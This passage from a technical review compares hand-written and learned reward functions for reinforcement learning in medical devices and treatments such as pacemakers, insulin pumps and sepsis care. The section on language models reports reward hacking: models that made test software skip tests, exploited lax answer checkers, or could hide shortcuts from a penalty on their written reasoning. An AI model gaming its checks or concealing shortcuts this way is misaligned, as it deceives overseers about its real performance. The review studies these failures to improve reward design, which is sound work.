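The same calculation applies to written rules. Suppose an upper rate rule ignores natural beats, and 200 of the 9,900 bad behaviours consist of pacing too soon after a natural beat. If the rule judges everything else correctly, it accepts the 100 good behaviours and these 200 bad ones, so two thirds of what it accepts is bad, a larger share than for the classifier. But the 200 mistakes all fit one description, so adding one clause to the rule removes them all. The classifier's 99 mistakes may have nothing in common,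 in which case people have to find and label each one separately.

### From average error to lost reward

A small average error in the reward does little harm if the trained policy visits the same situations that appear in the test data. The harm grows as the policy spends more time in situations where the reward is wrong, and a short derivation gives an upper bound on that harm.

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the proxy. Let D(s, a) be the share of the test data in which action a occurs in situation s, and let ε be the average size of the error, |R̂ − R|, over that data. A policy spends a share d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × η(s, a) of its discounted time taking action a in situation s. Suppose that for both the trained policy and the truly best policy, this share is never more than C times the share in the data:

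d(s, a) ≤ C × D(s, a)

The limit follows in four steps:

1. A policy's return is the sum of η × reward, so its returns under R̂ and R differ by at most the sum of η × |R̂ − R|. This equals the policy's average error divided by 1 − γ.
2. The policy visits nothing more than C times as often as the data did, so its average error is at most Cε. The two returns therefore differ by at most Cε ÷ (1 − γ).
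3. The trained policy has the highest return under R̂. It can beat the truly best policy there only if R̂ underrates the best policy, overrates the trained one, or both, each by at most Cε ÷ (1 − γ).
4. The trained policy's true return is therefore below the best possible one by at most the sum of these two errors:

regret ≤ 2Cε ÷ (1 − γ)

This shortfall is usually called regret. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. With an average error of 0.001 and C = 5, the regret is at most 1, or 1% of the maximum return. With the same error and C = 1,000, the upper bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 100.

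If the policy does something that never appears in the data, no finite C is large enough. This happened with Komp and colleagues' pacemaker classifier whenever a controller made a mistake before the last action in a window. More data would help only slowly, because a controller with three possible actions per step can fill a 20-step window in 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways, even before counting the heart's own beats. The 11,000 traces had 11 million steps in total.

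The derivation works for any R̂, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm fitted it. A written rule that ignores natural beats has a small average error on ordinary traces, because a normal device rarely paces just after a natural beat. The rule can still lead to a large regret if the trained controller paces at that moment all the time. Both sides are therefore warning about the product of C and ε, but they disagree about whether training amplifies errors more in written or in fitted rewards.

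### Why low test error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low test error in a reward model guarantees low regret for the policy trained on it. They also prove that for any fixed test error, however low, some realistic data distributions allow a policy with high regret.

The two results fit together because "sufficiently low" depends on the rarest situation in the data. Suppose good glucose control has a true reward of 0.9 per step and a dangerous low has 0. A conventional controller supplied the data, and dangerous lows make up 0.05% of it. A learned reward is exactly right everywhere except that it gives dangerous lows a score of 1:

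| | Good control | Permanent dangerous low |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| Learned reward per step | 0.9 | 1 |
| True reward per step | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learned return (γ = 0.99) | 90 | 100 |
| True return | 90 | 0 |

The average error is only 0.0005, so the reward model would look excellent on held-out data, but training a policy on it would favour holding the patient at a dangerous low, with a regret of 90. For that policy, C is 1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000. To guarantee a regret below 9, the average error would have to be below about 0.00002. Halving the number of dangerous lows in the data would halve this limit.

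Ordinary accuracy tests are therefore a poor check on a learned reward for a safety-critical device, because the records of any working device contain few dangerous situations. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding simulated emergencies to the data or by restricting the policy to situations that the data covers. However, Fluri and colleagues show that the mismatch between the reward's accuracy on the data and the policy's performance can persist under the penalties commonly used to restrict the policy.

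### Staying close to a safe policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different penalty. They start with a policy that people already trust and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions this policy produces. Engineers tend to have ordinary behaviour in mind when they write a reward, so a sensible hand-written proxy should meet this condition. A learned proxy should also meet it if its training data came from the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε.

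The correlation can break down when a new policy visits other situations. To measure how far it has moved, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' shares of time, p_new and p_safe:

χ² = sum over all situations and actions of (p_new − p_safe)² ÷ p_safe

Suppose a safe pump controller keeps glucose normal 78% of the time, high 20% and low 2%. A new controller keeps it normal 80% of the time, high 10% and low 10%. If we ignore differences in dosing, the change in highs adds 0.1² ÷ 0.2 = 0.05 to the divergence. The change in lows is slightly smaller, but it adds 0.08² ÷ 0.02 = 0.32 because lows were rare under the safe controller. The total is 0.37. Like C, the divergence becomes infinite if the new policy does something the safe one never did.

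The main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward. Both gains are per step and relative to the safe policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With r = 0.9, the new pump controller's proxy reward must rise by more than √(0.19 × 0.37) ≈ 0.27 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee that the patient benefits. If readings under the new controller were 79% normal, 19% high and 2% low, a rise of just over 0.01 standard deviations would be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ².

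Developers of language models already penalise distance from an earlier model, usually measuring it by comparing the probabilities of actions in each situation. In an insulin pump, this can miss a controller that gives slightly less insulin than the safe controller at every step. Each dose is close to the safe controller's, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. Their penalty instead compares the situations that the policies reach. They estimate it with a second neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, much as the classifier in VICE separates a policy's states from the user's examples.

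They tested the penalties on the insulin task, with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. The safe policy imitated a conventional controller. The table gives each method's median true reward, in thousands, over five runs at its best penalty strength. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Safe policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
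| Penalty on action probabilities (KL, the usual measure) | −73.4 |
| Penalty on action probabilities (χ²) | −74.8 |
| Penalty on situations and actions reached (KL) | −48.9 |
| Penalty on situations and actions reached (χ²) | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the pump did about eight times worse than the safe policy. Penalising action probabilities prevented this failure but brought no improvement over the safe policy. The χ² penalty on situations and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

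The researchers could choose the best penalty strength only because they could measure the true reward. They tried seven strengths of the most successful penalty, and all did much better than no penalty, but only three beat the safe policy. The weakest scored −164.0 and the strongest −113.3. The theory recommends a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation with the true reward, which an engineer working with a real patient would have to estimate.

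The method also needs a safe policy worth staying close to. An existing insulin controller is a reasonable choice. A patient whose best pacing rate is far outside the old pacemaker's range would gain little, because the penalty is largest for big departures from the old policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a learned proxy. They trained a language model on a small reward model fitted to preferences, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Both hand-specified and learned proxies therefore failed when optimised without a penalty, and the same penalty helped with both. The sizes of the failures can't be compared because the tasks and scales differed. The larger reward model was an imperfect standard, since the researchers found that a policy could hack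 it too.

### Evidence from language models

Language models provide the largest body of experience with both kinds of reward. DeepSeek used only hand-written checks for the reasoning tasks of its R1 models, such as comparing final answers with known solutions or running the model's code against tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that they had seen policies hack neural reward models during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing power. They used learned rewards for general requests such as writing, where no rule can judge the answer. But they added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them could lead to hacking.

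Rule-based checking can be manipulated, although the company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls it resistant to manipulation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to end a program before all its tests had run, and to make the testing software skip tests. The arithmetic checker that Egashira and colleagues built in 2026 was also a written program, and it ruined the model's training by accepting any answer that contained the word "python".

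A hand-written penalty can also apply to the wrong thing. For example, a developer may want to discourage a language model from taking shortcuts but penalise it only when its written reasoning mentions them. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts, which may be easier than no longer taking them. Similarly, a device penalised for logged faults could learn to avoid whatever triggers the log.

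Huang, Zeng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They trained the same language model on the same mathematics problems with different checkers. One was a hand-written program that compared answers with the known solution. In other runs, a language model re-examined the answers the program had rejected. They also tested xVerify, a learned checker that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The table shows the scores on a 2024 mathematics competition. A separate, stronger model checked whether the rewards were deserved.

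| Checker | Competition score | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Written program | 15.3 | None found |
| Program plus general-purpose model | 20.4 | None found |
| Program plus model fine-tuned for checking | 17.8 | Began after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify | 21.7 | None found |

The written program almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on the hardest set of mathematics problems it rejected 22% of correct ones, usually because they were in an unexpected format. In Huang and colleagues' test on a fixed set of answers, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the general-purpose model it came from. During training, however, the policy learned that the fine-tuned model would accept a single bracket or a long string of nonsense, and the policy's rewards rose sharply while its real performance collapsed.

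The general-purpose model had similar weaknesses. When the researchers attacked it deliberately, it accepted 23.6% of answers that consisted of empty symbols. They suggest that the policy in their experiment was too weak to discover this. If so, the absence of hacking in a training run depends partly on the policy, and a stronger one might have hacked the same checker. The eight successful pacemaker controllers each saw only eight bits, so they may also have been too limited to exploit flaws in their reward.

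In this experiment, the written check failed more safely than the fine-tuned one, but its design explains part of the difference. It listed what counts as correct and rejected everything else, so an omission made it reject a good answer. Many safety rules instead list what is forbidden and permit everything else, so an omission makes them accept something harmful, as when the upper rate rule leaves out natural beats. Learned rewards can also default to either rejecting or accepting. VICE, for example, tends to reject good behaviour that the user's examples omit. For a pacemaker, neither default is harmless, because a controller that learns to withhold a needed pace can also injure the patient.

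### What comparison would settle the question

None of these experiments compares a carefully written reward with a carefully learned one on a medical device. Huang and colleagues gave their written checker the right answer to every problem, but no such answer key exists for a patient's heart. The work on reward repair compared learning a reward from scratch with correcting a written one, but that written reward contained a deliberate fault. Dole, Komp and their colleagues trained pacemaker controllers with both written and learned rewards, but for different devices and with different algorithms.

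A fair test could use a simulated insulin pump. An independent group would define the true reward with clinicians and keep it secret from the teams being compared. Some teams would write a reward by hand, others would learn one from labels, and others would combine the two, each with the same number of clinician hours. Each approach would need several teams so that one gifted engineer or careless labeller could not decide the result.

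The independent group would train policies on every reward with the same algorithm, then repeat this with larger networks and longer training, as Pan and colleagues did. It would plot the true reward at each stage and count dangerous lows separately, since a good average can hide them. Some simulated patients should have habits the teams never saw, such as hard exercise or irregular meals. Critics of written rewards would predict that these do well up to some level of optimisation and then fail in ways nobody had listed, while critics of learned rewards would expect failures mostly in situations that were rare or absent in the labelled data.

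Showing that a harm is rare takes a long test. If a controller causes no dangerous low in n hours, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per hour. To show that such lows happen less than about once in 80 years of use, each controller would need its own run of 2.1 million simulated hours without one, which is as many hours as Fox and colleagues used for all their experiments.

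The teams should take the test twice. In the first round they would keep their original reward, which would show how badly each kind fails when nobody intervenes. In the second they could watch the trained policies and correct the reward, by adding a rule or labelling new traces, within a fixed number of extra hours. A written reward might fail worse in the first round and still do better in the second if one more rule is enough to fix it.

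## What clinicians can write down and what they can label

Giving every team the same number of clinician hours is fair only if clinicians can use those hours well. A team that writes a reward by hand needs clinicians to state what they want as rules and numbers, while a team that learns one needs them to judge cases or needs records of their past decisions. Clinicians may be able to convey some medical knowledge in only one of these ways. Researchers have tried both, mostly in diabetes and intensive care.

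### A glucose reward in a simulator

Glucose looks like an easy case for a written reward, because a sensor measures it and doctors broadly agree on the healthy range. The hard part is weighing highs against lows. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, used this reward, where g is glucose in mmol/L (1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL):

- reward = −(g − 6)² ÷ 5, if g is below 6
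- reward = −(g − 6)² ÷ 10, if g is 6 or above

At the same distance from 6, a low reading gets twice the penalty of a high one, but high readings can be much further from 6. A reading of 3 (54 mg/dL) has a penalty of 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, and a reading of 12 (216 mg/dL) has a penalty of 36 ÷ 10 = 3.6. A controller could therefore accept two readings of 3 to avoid one reading of 12 without increasing the total penalty. Even a reading of zero, which nobody could survive, has a penalty of only 7.2, the same as 261 mg/dL.

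The risk score that Fox and colleagues used assigns 70 mg/dL at least as much risk as 280, whereas the formula above penalizes 280 about ten times as much as 70. Both formulas draw on earlier diabetes research, so a team that copies a published reward also copies how it trades off low against high glucose, perhaps without noticing. A clinician who could not have written either formula can still say whether 280 is much worse than 70, and EARS uses questions of this kind.

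Thomas and colleagues tested their reward on a dosing rule for injections before meals:

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrate ÷ CR

The right values of CF and CR differ between patients. A specialist usually makes an educated guess and adjusts it every three to six months. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, which were close to ideal for the virtual patient in the study, the dose is 11.6 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, the dose is 14.1 units, and the patient often had dangerously low glucose with those settings.

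A learning algorithm received daily results for random settings within a range that a specialist might choose, then picked the narrower range with the highest estimated reward. The reward penalised lows, but the algorithm often picked settings that made them worse. Thomas and colleagues then added a separate score that counted only lows. A second version of the algorithm changed the settings only if the data showed, with about 95% confidence, that this score would not get worse. This version never made lows worse in the trials, and with six months of data it almost always found an acceptable change.

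The original algorithm failed mainly when it had little data. With about 75 days of results, it too avoided making lows worse at least 95% of the time. The study used only one virtual patient. Still, a clinician can supply the separate score much more easily than a formula. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the score could be −1 for an unacceptable outcome and 0 for any other. A clinician could then mark the bad days without deciding how many highs are as bad as one low.

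### Sepsis rewards in past records

No single reading measures how well sepsis treatment is going. Most studies use intensive-care records divided into steps of about four hours, and their policies choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Everyone can name survival as the goal. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) gave a reward of +1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 at every other step. Its data contained 335,703 steps from 21,189 stays, so each stay had one nonzero reward for about 16 decisions. That reward is an unreliable measure of treatment quality because some patients survive poor treatment and others die despite excellent treatment.

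Other researchers add feedback at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which used records of 17,898 patients, based its reward on lactate, which often rises when tissues lack oxygen, and on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Riachi and colleagues give the formula for this type of reward:

reward = C₀ × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0) + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

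The three constants are negative, so a rise in either measure lowers the reward. The tanh function caps the effect of a large change in lactate at 1. At the end of the stay, the policy gets +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not.

When a reward is based on changes in SOFA score, a patient's later recovery can cancel the penalty for a dangerous decline, which a clinician might not expect. Without discounting, the C₁ term gives the same total to a patient whose score goes from 8 to 7 to 6 and one whose score goes from 8 to 14 to 6, although the second came much closer to dying. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that a reward based on SOFA cannot guarantee that a patient is safe at every point.

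The lactate term can even reward a deterioration. If lactate rises by 2 in one step, the penalty is 0.964 times the size of C₂. If it then falls by 0.5 in each of the next four steps, the policy receives 4 × 0.462 = 1.848 times the size of C₂. Lactate is back where it started, but the policy has a net reward of 0.884 times the size of C₂, whereas it would have received nothing from this term if lactate had stayed constant. Clinicians would agree that lactate should fall, but they would not agree that this pattern should score higher than stable lactate.

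A known remedy is to choose a measure of the patient's health, Φ, and add only γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the survival reward. The intermediate gains and losses then cancel, so the policy that is best for survival stays the best. Riachi and colleagues note that the step-by-step sepsis rewards do not have this form. Changes in SOFA are still commonly used as rewards, for example in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024).

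Several policies trained on past records have recommended doubtful treatment. The best-known example is the SOFA-based policy that gave the sickest patients less treatment. Riachi and colleagues describe others:

- Komorowski and colleagues used a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for death. Their policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. They cited research suggesting that early vasopressors might help, but the records alone could not show whether the policy was right.
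- A policy that could decide only when to put septic patients on a ventilator did so more often than physicians. It may have had too few examples of the harm this can cause.
- A policy for ordering blood tests lost reward when SOFA rose. Doctors test the sickest patients most, so in the records frequent testing goes with high scores, and the reward wrongly penalises it.

Yan and colleagues responded by adding written limits on the patient's condition and keeping the policy close to situations found in the records. They estimate from past records that their policy would cut deaths by 78% compared with the clinicians' decisions, but no patient has received the treatment.

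### Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions

Doctors' decisions might reveal considerations they cannot write down. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) infers a reward function from the vasopressor doses clinicians give sepsis patients. It argues that getting a full list of considerations from clinicians is hard, and that an inferred reward could show whether their real goals match their stated ones.

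The trouble is that very different goals can lead to the same decisions. Riachi and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues on when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. The reward had seven weights, covering abnormal vital signs, time on the ventilator, and successful and failed attempts to remove it. Yu and colleagues inferred the weights from doctors' decisions, then compared the resulting policy with one trained on seven equal weights:

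| Reward | Same ventilator decision as doctors | Same sedative dose as doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred weights | 99.6% | 54.2% |
| Equal weights | 99.7% | 53.5% |

The inferred weights were far from equal, yet the two policies matched the doctors about equally often. If such different weights fit about equally well, the inferred ones are weak evidence of what the doctors wanted. The high agreement on ventilator status means little, because doctors rarely change that status from one step to the next.

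Past decisions also reflect reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose a nurse withholds insulin from a patient whose glucose is 200 mg/dL because the patient is about to miss lunch, and the record shows only the reading and that no insulin was given. An algorithm that treats the decision as correct will infer that 200 mg/dL is acceptable. According to Riachi and colleagues, doctors' choices can also depend on a patient's age, social position or comfort, or on pressure to prescribe antibiotics.

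Outcomes can mislead in the same way. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors were more likely to give them intensive care. A model trained on those records can learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. In Oberst and Sontag's study of simulated sepsis patients, a policy learned without glucose readings recommended stopping treatment for a patient whose glucose was dangerously low but whose other signs were normal.

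Using only the records of patients who did well removes some bad decisions but leaves mostly milder cases. Peng and colleagues built a sepsis policy that copied what doctors had done for the most similar survivors, and it tended to recommend doing nothing. They suspected this was because the survivors had been healthier and had needed less treatment.

Even accurate inference is limited, because when a reward makes current practice optimal, a policy cannot earn more reward by improving on that practice. Riachi and colleagues still consider inferred rewards a useful starting point because designers can examine and change them.

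### How far experts disagree

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) measured how far doctors' insulin doses differed from an expert panel's. Fifteen physicians and a learned policy recommended doses for 40 hospital patients, 226 doses in all.

| Who recommended the dose | Average difference from the panel |
|---|---|
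| Five physicians with 1–3 years of experience | 1.46 units |
| Five physicians with 4–7 years | 1.27 units |
| Learned policy | 1.18 units |
| Five physicians with 8–20 years | 0.95 units |

Even the most experienced group differed from the panel by nearly a unit on average, so a reward learned from one doctor's doses would include that doctor's habits. But the table shows only agreement with other experts, and a dose that differs from the panel's is not necessarily worse for the patient.

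Direct comparisons gave steadier overall results. Three experts who did not know where each plan came from preferred the policy's plan to the treating physician's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% of the time when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. Many individual answers could still have changed between reviews if changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

Doctors at the bedside were less consistent. In a separate study of 20 patients, they adopted 77.5% of the policy's plans in the second review, a much larger share than in the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. A reward trained on whether doctors accept a plan could therefore partly measure how familiar they are with the system.

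Engineers can also use disagreement between clinicians to find where to ask for a rule. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues search for situations in which clinicians treat low blood pressure very differently. An engineer could ask the clinicians why they differed in those cases. The reason might be a missing measurement, a difference in goals, or a choice that does not matter, and a label alone cannot distinguish these.

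### Rewards that past records can test

A reward can express a doctor's wishes well and still lead to a policy that nobody can evaluate without trying it on patients. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) therefore ask which rewards lead to policies that can be evaluated from existing patient records. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features and call a set of weights admissible if the policy trained with those weights passes two tests.

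The consistency test requires the policy's estimated value to be close to the value of the clinicians' behaviour under the same reward. If the clinicians' value is 10 and the tolerance is 0.25, the policy's value must lie between 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8 and 10 ÷ 0.75 = 13.3. A much higher policy value suggests that the designer left something the clinicians cared about out of the reward.

The evaluability test limits how uncertain that estimate can be. If the policy's estimated value is 12 and the tolerance is again 0.25, the lower confidence limit must be at least 0.75 × 12 = 9, so a policy with a lower limit of 5 fails.

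The uncertainty depends on how many past patients happened to receive the treatment that the policy recommends. The standard calculation gives each patient a weight ρ, which is large if the policy would probably have made the same decisions and small if it would not. The effective sample size is:

N = (sum of ρ)² ÷ (sum of ρ²)

If 10 patients out of 100 have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, N is 10² ÷ 10 = 10. The other 90 patients provide no information about the policy.

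Prasad and colleagues applied the tests to 6,883 intensive-care admissions of patients on ventilators. Their reward penalized more than 48 hours on the ventilator, putting a patient back on it, and abnormal vital signs while off it. When a designer's weights fail the tests, the algorithm searches for the nearest admissible ones. The adjusted weights below are in the same order as the penalties.

| What the designer penalises | Effective sample size before adjustment | Effective sample size after adjustment | Adjusted weights |
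|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Returns to the ventilator only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

A hospital that wanted only to shorten ventilation would have had evidence about the resulting policy equivalent to data from two patients. The adjustment raised this to 13 patients, which is still very little evidence for a decision about life support.

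Two of the adjusted rewards have a negative weight on a penalty, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. One gives the bonus for keeping patients on the ventilator beyond 48 hours, and the other for having to put them back on it. A clinician who read the three numbers would reject both rewards, so an admissible reward still needs a medical review.

The tests also favour policies close to current practice. Clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators longer than necessary, which was one reason for the project, and most of the admissible rewards led to similarly cautious policies. A better policy that no doctor has tried would fail the tests because the records contain no evidence about it. Prasad and colleagues therefore suggest changing the policy in small steps and using the records from each step to evaluate the next.

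### Language models that draft the reward

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, hand most of the writing to a language model. Their system, medR, works in four steps:

1. A program summarises each measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how closely it correlates with death and with treatment.
2. A language model repeatedly selects the measurements that matter for the disease and explains why. The program keeps those with enough votes, and clinicians check them.
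3. The language model writes several candidate rewards as Python code.
4. The program scores each candidate on three criteria and picks the best compromise. The total reward should be higher for patients who survived with stable organs, lower when the measurements were out of date, and higher when patients improved on small doses.

Each candidate has the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) − treatment cost. Φ is a health score that gives old measurements less weight and shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage long stays. Unlike the remedy for the sepsis rewards, this formula has no separate reward for survival. When the steps are added up with discounting, the health scores in the middle cancel:

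total = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) − discounted treatment costs

T is the number of steps. When two stays have the same length and treatment costs, their totals depend only on the patient's condition at the start and end. A patient who goes into shock on the second day and recovers gets the same score as one who improves steadily. Yan and colleagues identified this weakness in SOFA rewards.

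Xu and colleagues compared medR with other rewards on the records of 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 ventilator patients and 857 dialysis patients. The table shows the estimated value of each policy. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
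| Step-by-step changes in condition | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Code from GPT-5 in a single attempt | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

medR with GPT-4 had the best score of these rewards on each task, but its lead over the best hand-written reward was clear only for ventilation. In sepsis the confidence intervals overlap, and in dialysis medR was almost level with the survival reward. The comparison with GPT-5 suggests that the structure around the language model mattered more than the model, although newer models might write better code unaided.

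The scores came from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. A high score therefore means that a policy did well by DeepSeek-R1's criteria for good care, and the clinicians' low scores could reflect faults in those criteria. Estimating values from records can also mislead. Riachi and colleagues describe a study in which this method estimated that a policy ordering blood tests at random 1% of the time gained more information than the doctors, who ordered more tests.

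*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical care. Games come with a score, but in healthcare people have to design, validate and interpret one. The paper calls for researchers to benchmark rewards and publish them as contributions in their own right. The fault in the lactate term supports this argument, since a published test could have caught it. But a better reward alone might not have prevented the undertreatment of the sickest sepsis patients, because the gap in the records would have remained.

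### Trials in patients

The insulin policy that Wang and colleagues compared with physicians has also been used to treat patients. The researchers trained it on a model of how each patient's glucose would respond, built from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes. The reward was written by hand to reflect glucose control. In one test set, total reward had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of glucose readings between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. The policy also learned to imitate clinicians' past doses, which kept its recommendations within a reasonable range.

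In the first trial, 16 hospital patients followed the policy's recommendations for five days, subject to a physician's approval. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last days. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below it barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, and patients admitted to hospital for glucose control would probably have improved under ordinary care.

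*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a system called iNCDSS with 149 patients at three hospitals in China. The paper traces iNCDSS to earlier work that matches the study by Wang and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* also describes building an insulin system based on reinforcement learning. iNCDSS is therefore very probably Wang and colleagues' policy or a close successor.

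For five days, one group received doses recommended by the system and the other received doses chosen by senior physicians. Patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group. The difference, adjusted for hospital and initial glucose control, was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the physicians if the lower end of the interval stayed above −6, and the result met that criterion. Neither group had any severe hypoglycemia.

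Physicians reviewed all 760 recommendations and accepted 752, so the trial tested a policy under supervision, unlike a pump that doses by itself. No group received doses from a policy trained on a different reward, so the trial cannot show how much the reward contributed to the system's performance.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large randomised trial of reinforcement learning outside insulin treatment, but a poor exercise suggestion is usually far less dangerous than a wrong insulin dose. The sepsis policies are much harder to try on patients, because a doctor treating sepsis may never find out whether another dose would have saved the patient. With insulin, a doctor can see from the next day's readings whether a dose was too high.

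## What can be checked before a patient depends on the device

A physician can refuse an insulin dose that a program recommends, but nobody has time to object when a pump or pacemaker acts by itself. Engineers therefore need most of their evidence before a patient depends on the device. They can check whether the reward expresses what clinicians want, whether the trained policy satisfies a written requirement, and whether patients do better with the device than without it. Success on one check does not guarantee success on the others. For example, in the 2021 single-chamber experiment, the reward was correct for every size of time step, but the learner still failed at the finest one.

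| Check | With a written reward | With a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reward matches the intention | People can read it, and programs can search it for contradictions | People can only try it on examples |
| The policy satisfies a written requirement | Possible, and the requirement may already exist | Possible once somebody writes the requirement |
| The device helps patients | Needs a clinical study | Needs a clinical study |

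### Checking the reward itself

Two engineers can independently translate the same English requirements into automata. If both divide time into the same ticks, a program can search for a trace that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. Suppose one engineer included natural beats in the upper rate rule and the other forgot them. The search would find a trace with a pace 200 ms after a natural beat, and a cardiologist could decide which automaton is right. The search would miss the error if both engineers forgot natural beats.

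A neural reward classifier is much harder to check exhaustively. Each step in the logs of Komp and colleagues is one of five symbols, so there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible 20-step logs. A program that graded a million logs a second would take three years to grade them all, and someone would still have to judge whether the grades were right. There are about 10⁷⁰ possible 100-step logs. Engineers therefore have to choose which logs to test, and a sensible choice is those on which the classifier disagrees with whatever rules they have managed to write.

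### Model checking a pacemaker

A test runs a device on a sample of heartbeats, while a model checker explores every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. The checker either proves that a requirement always holds or returns a sequence of events that breaks it.

In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues used UPPAAL, a model checker for automata with clocks. They modelled the pacemaker as five automata, one for each of its main timers. In their heart model, each chamber can beat at any moment between a minimum and a maximum wait after its last beat or pace. With a minimum of zero and no maximum, the model covers every possible sequence of beats.

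To check the lower rate limit, they added a monitor with a clock, t, that restarts at every ventricular event. The requirement is:

A[] (Pvv.two_a imply Pvv.t ≤ TLRI)

The requirement is that successive ventricular events are never more than a second apart. In the formula, "A[]" means "at every moment of every possible run", "Pvv.two_a" means that the monitor has just detected a second ventricular event, and TLRI is the lower rate interval, here 1,000 ms. The basic pacemaker met this requirement. It also never paced the ventricle within 400 ms of the last ventricular event, whether natural or paced.

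Jiang and colleagues then added two features found in real devices and repeated both checks:

| Pacemaker model | Lower rate limit | Upper rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Holds | Holds |
| With mode switching | Fails, with a pace up to 150 ms late | Holds |
| With correction of endless loops | Holds | Holds |

Mode switching protects patients whose atria sometimes beat far too fast. A dual-chamber pacemaker would otherwise pass many of these beats on to the ventricles, so the device temporarily stops following the atria. The error occurs when it starts following them again. Suppose the last ventricular beat was at 0 ms, so the next pace is due at 1,000 ms. An atrial beat at 900 ms makes the device switch back, and it then waits the usual AV delay of 150 ms. It paces at 1,050 ms, 50 ms late.

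A delay of this size would rarely hurt anyone, but it shows that a new feature can break a property engineers already proved. Retraining can change a policy more than adding a feature changes a program, so engineers would have to repeat the proof for each new policy.

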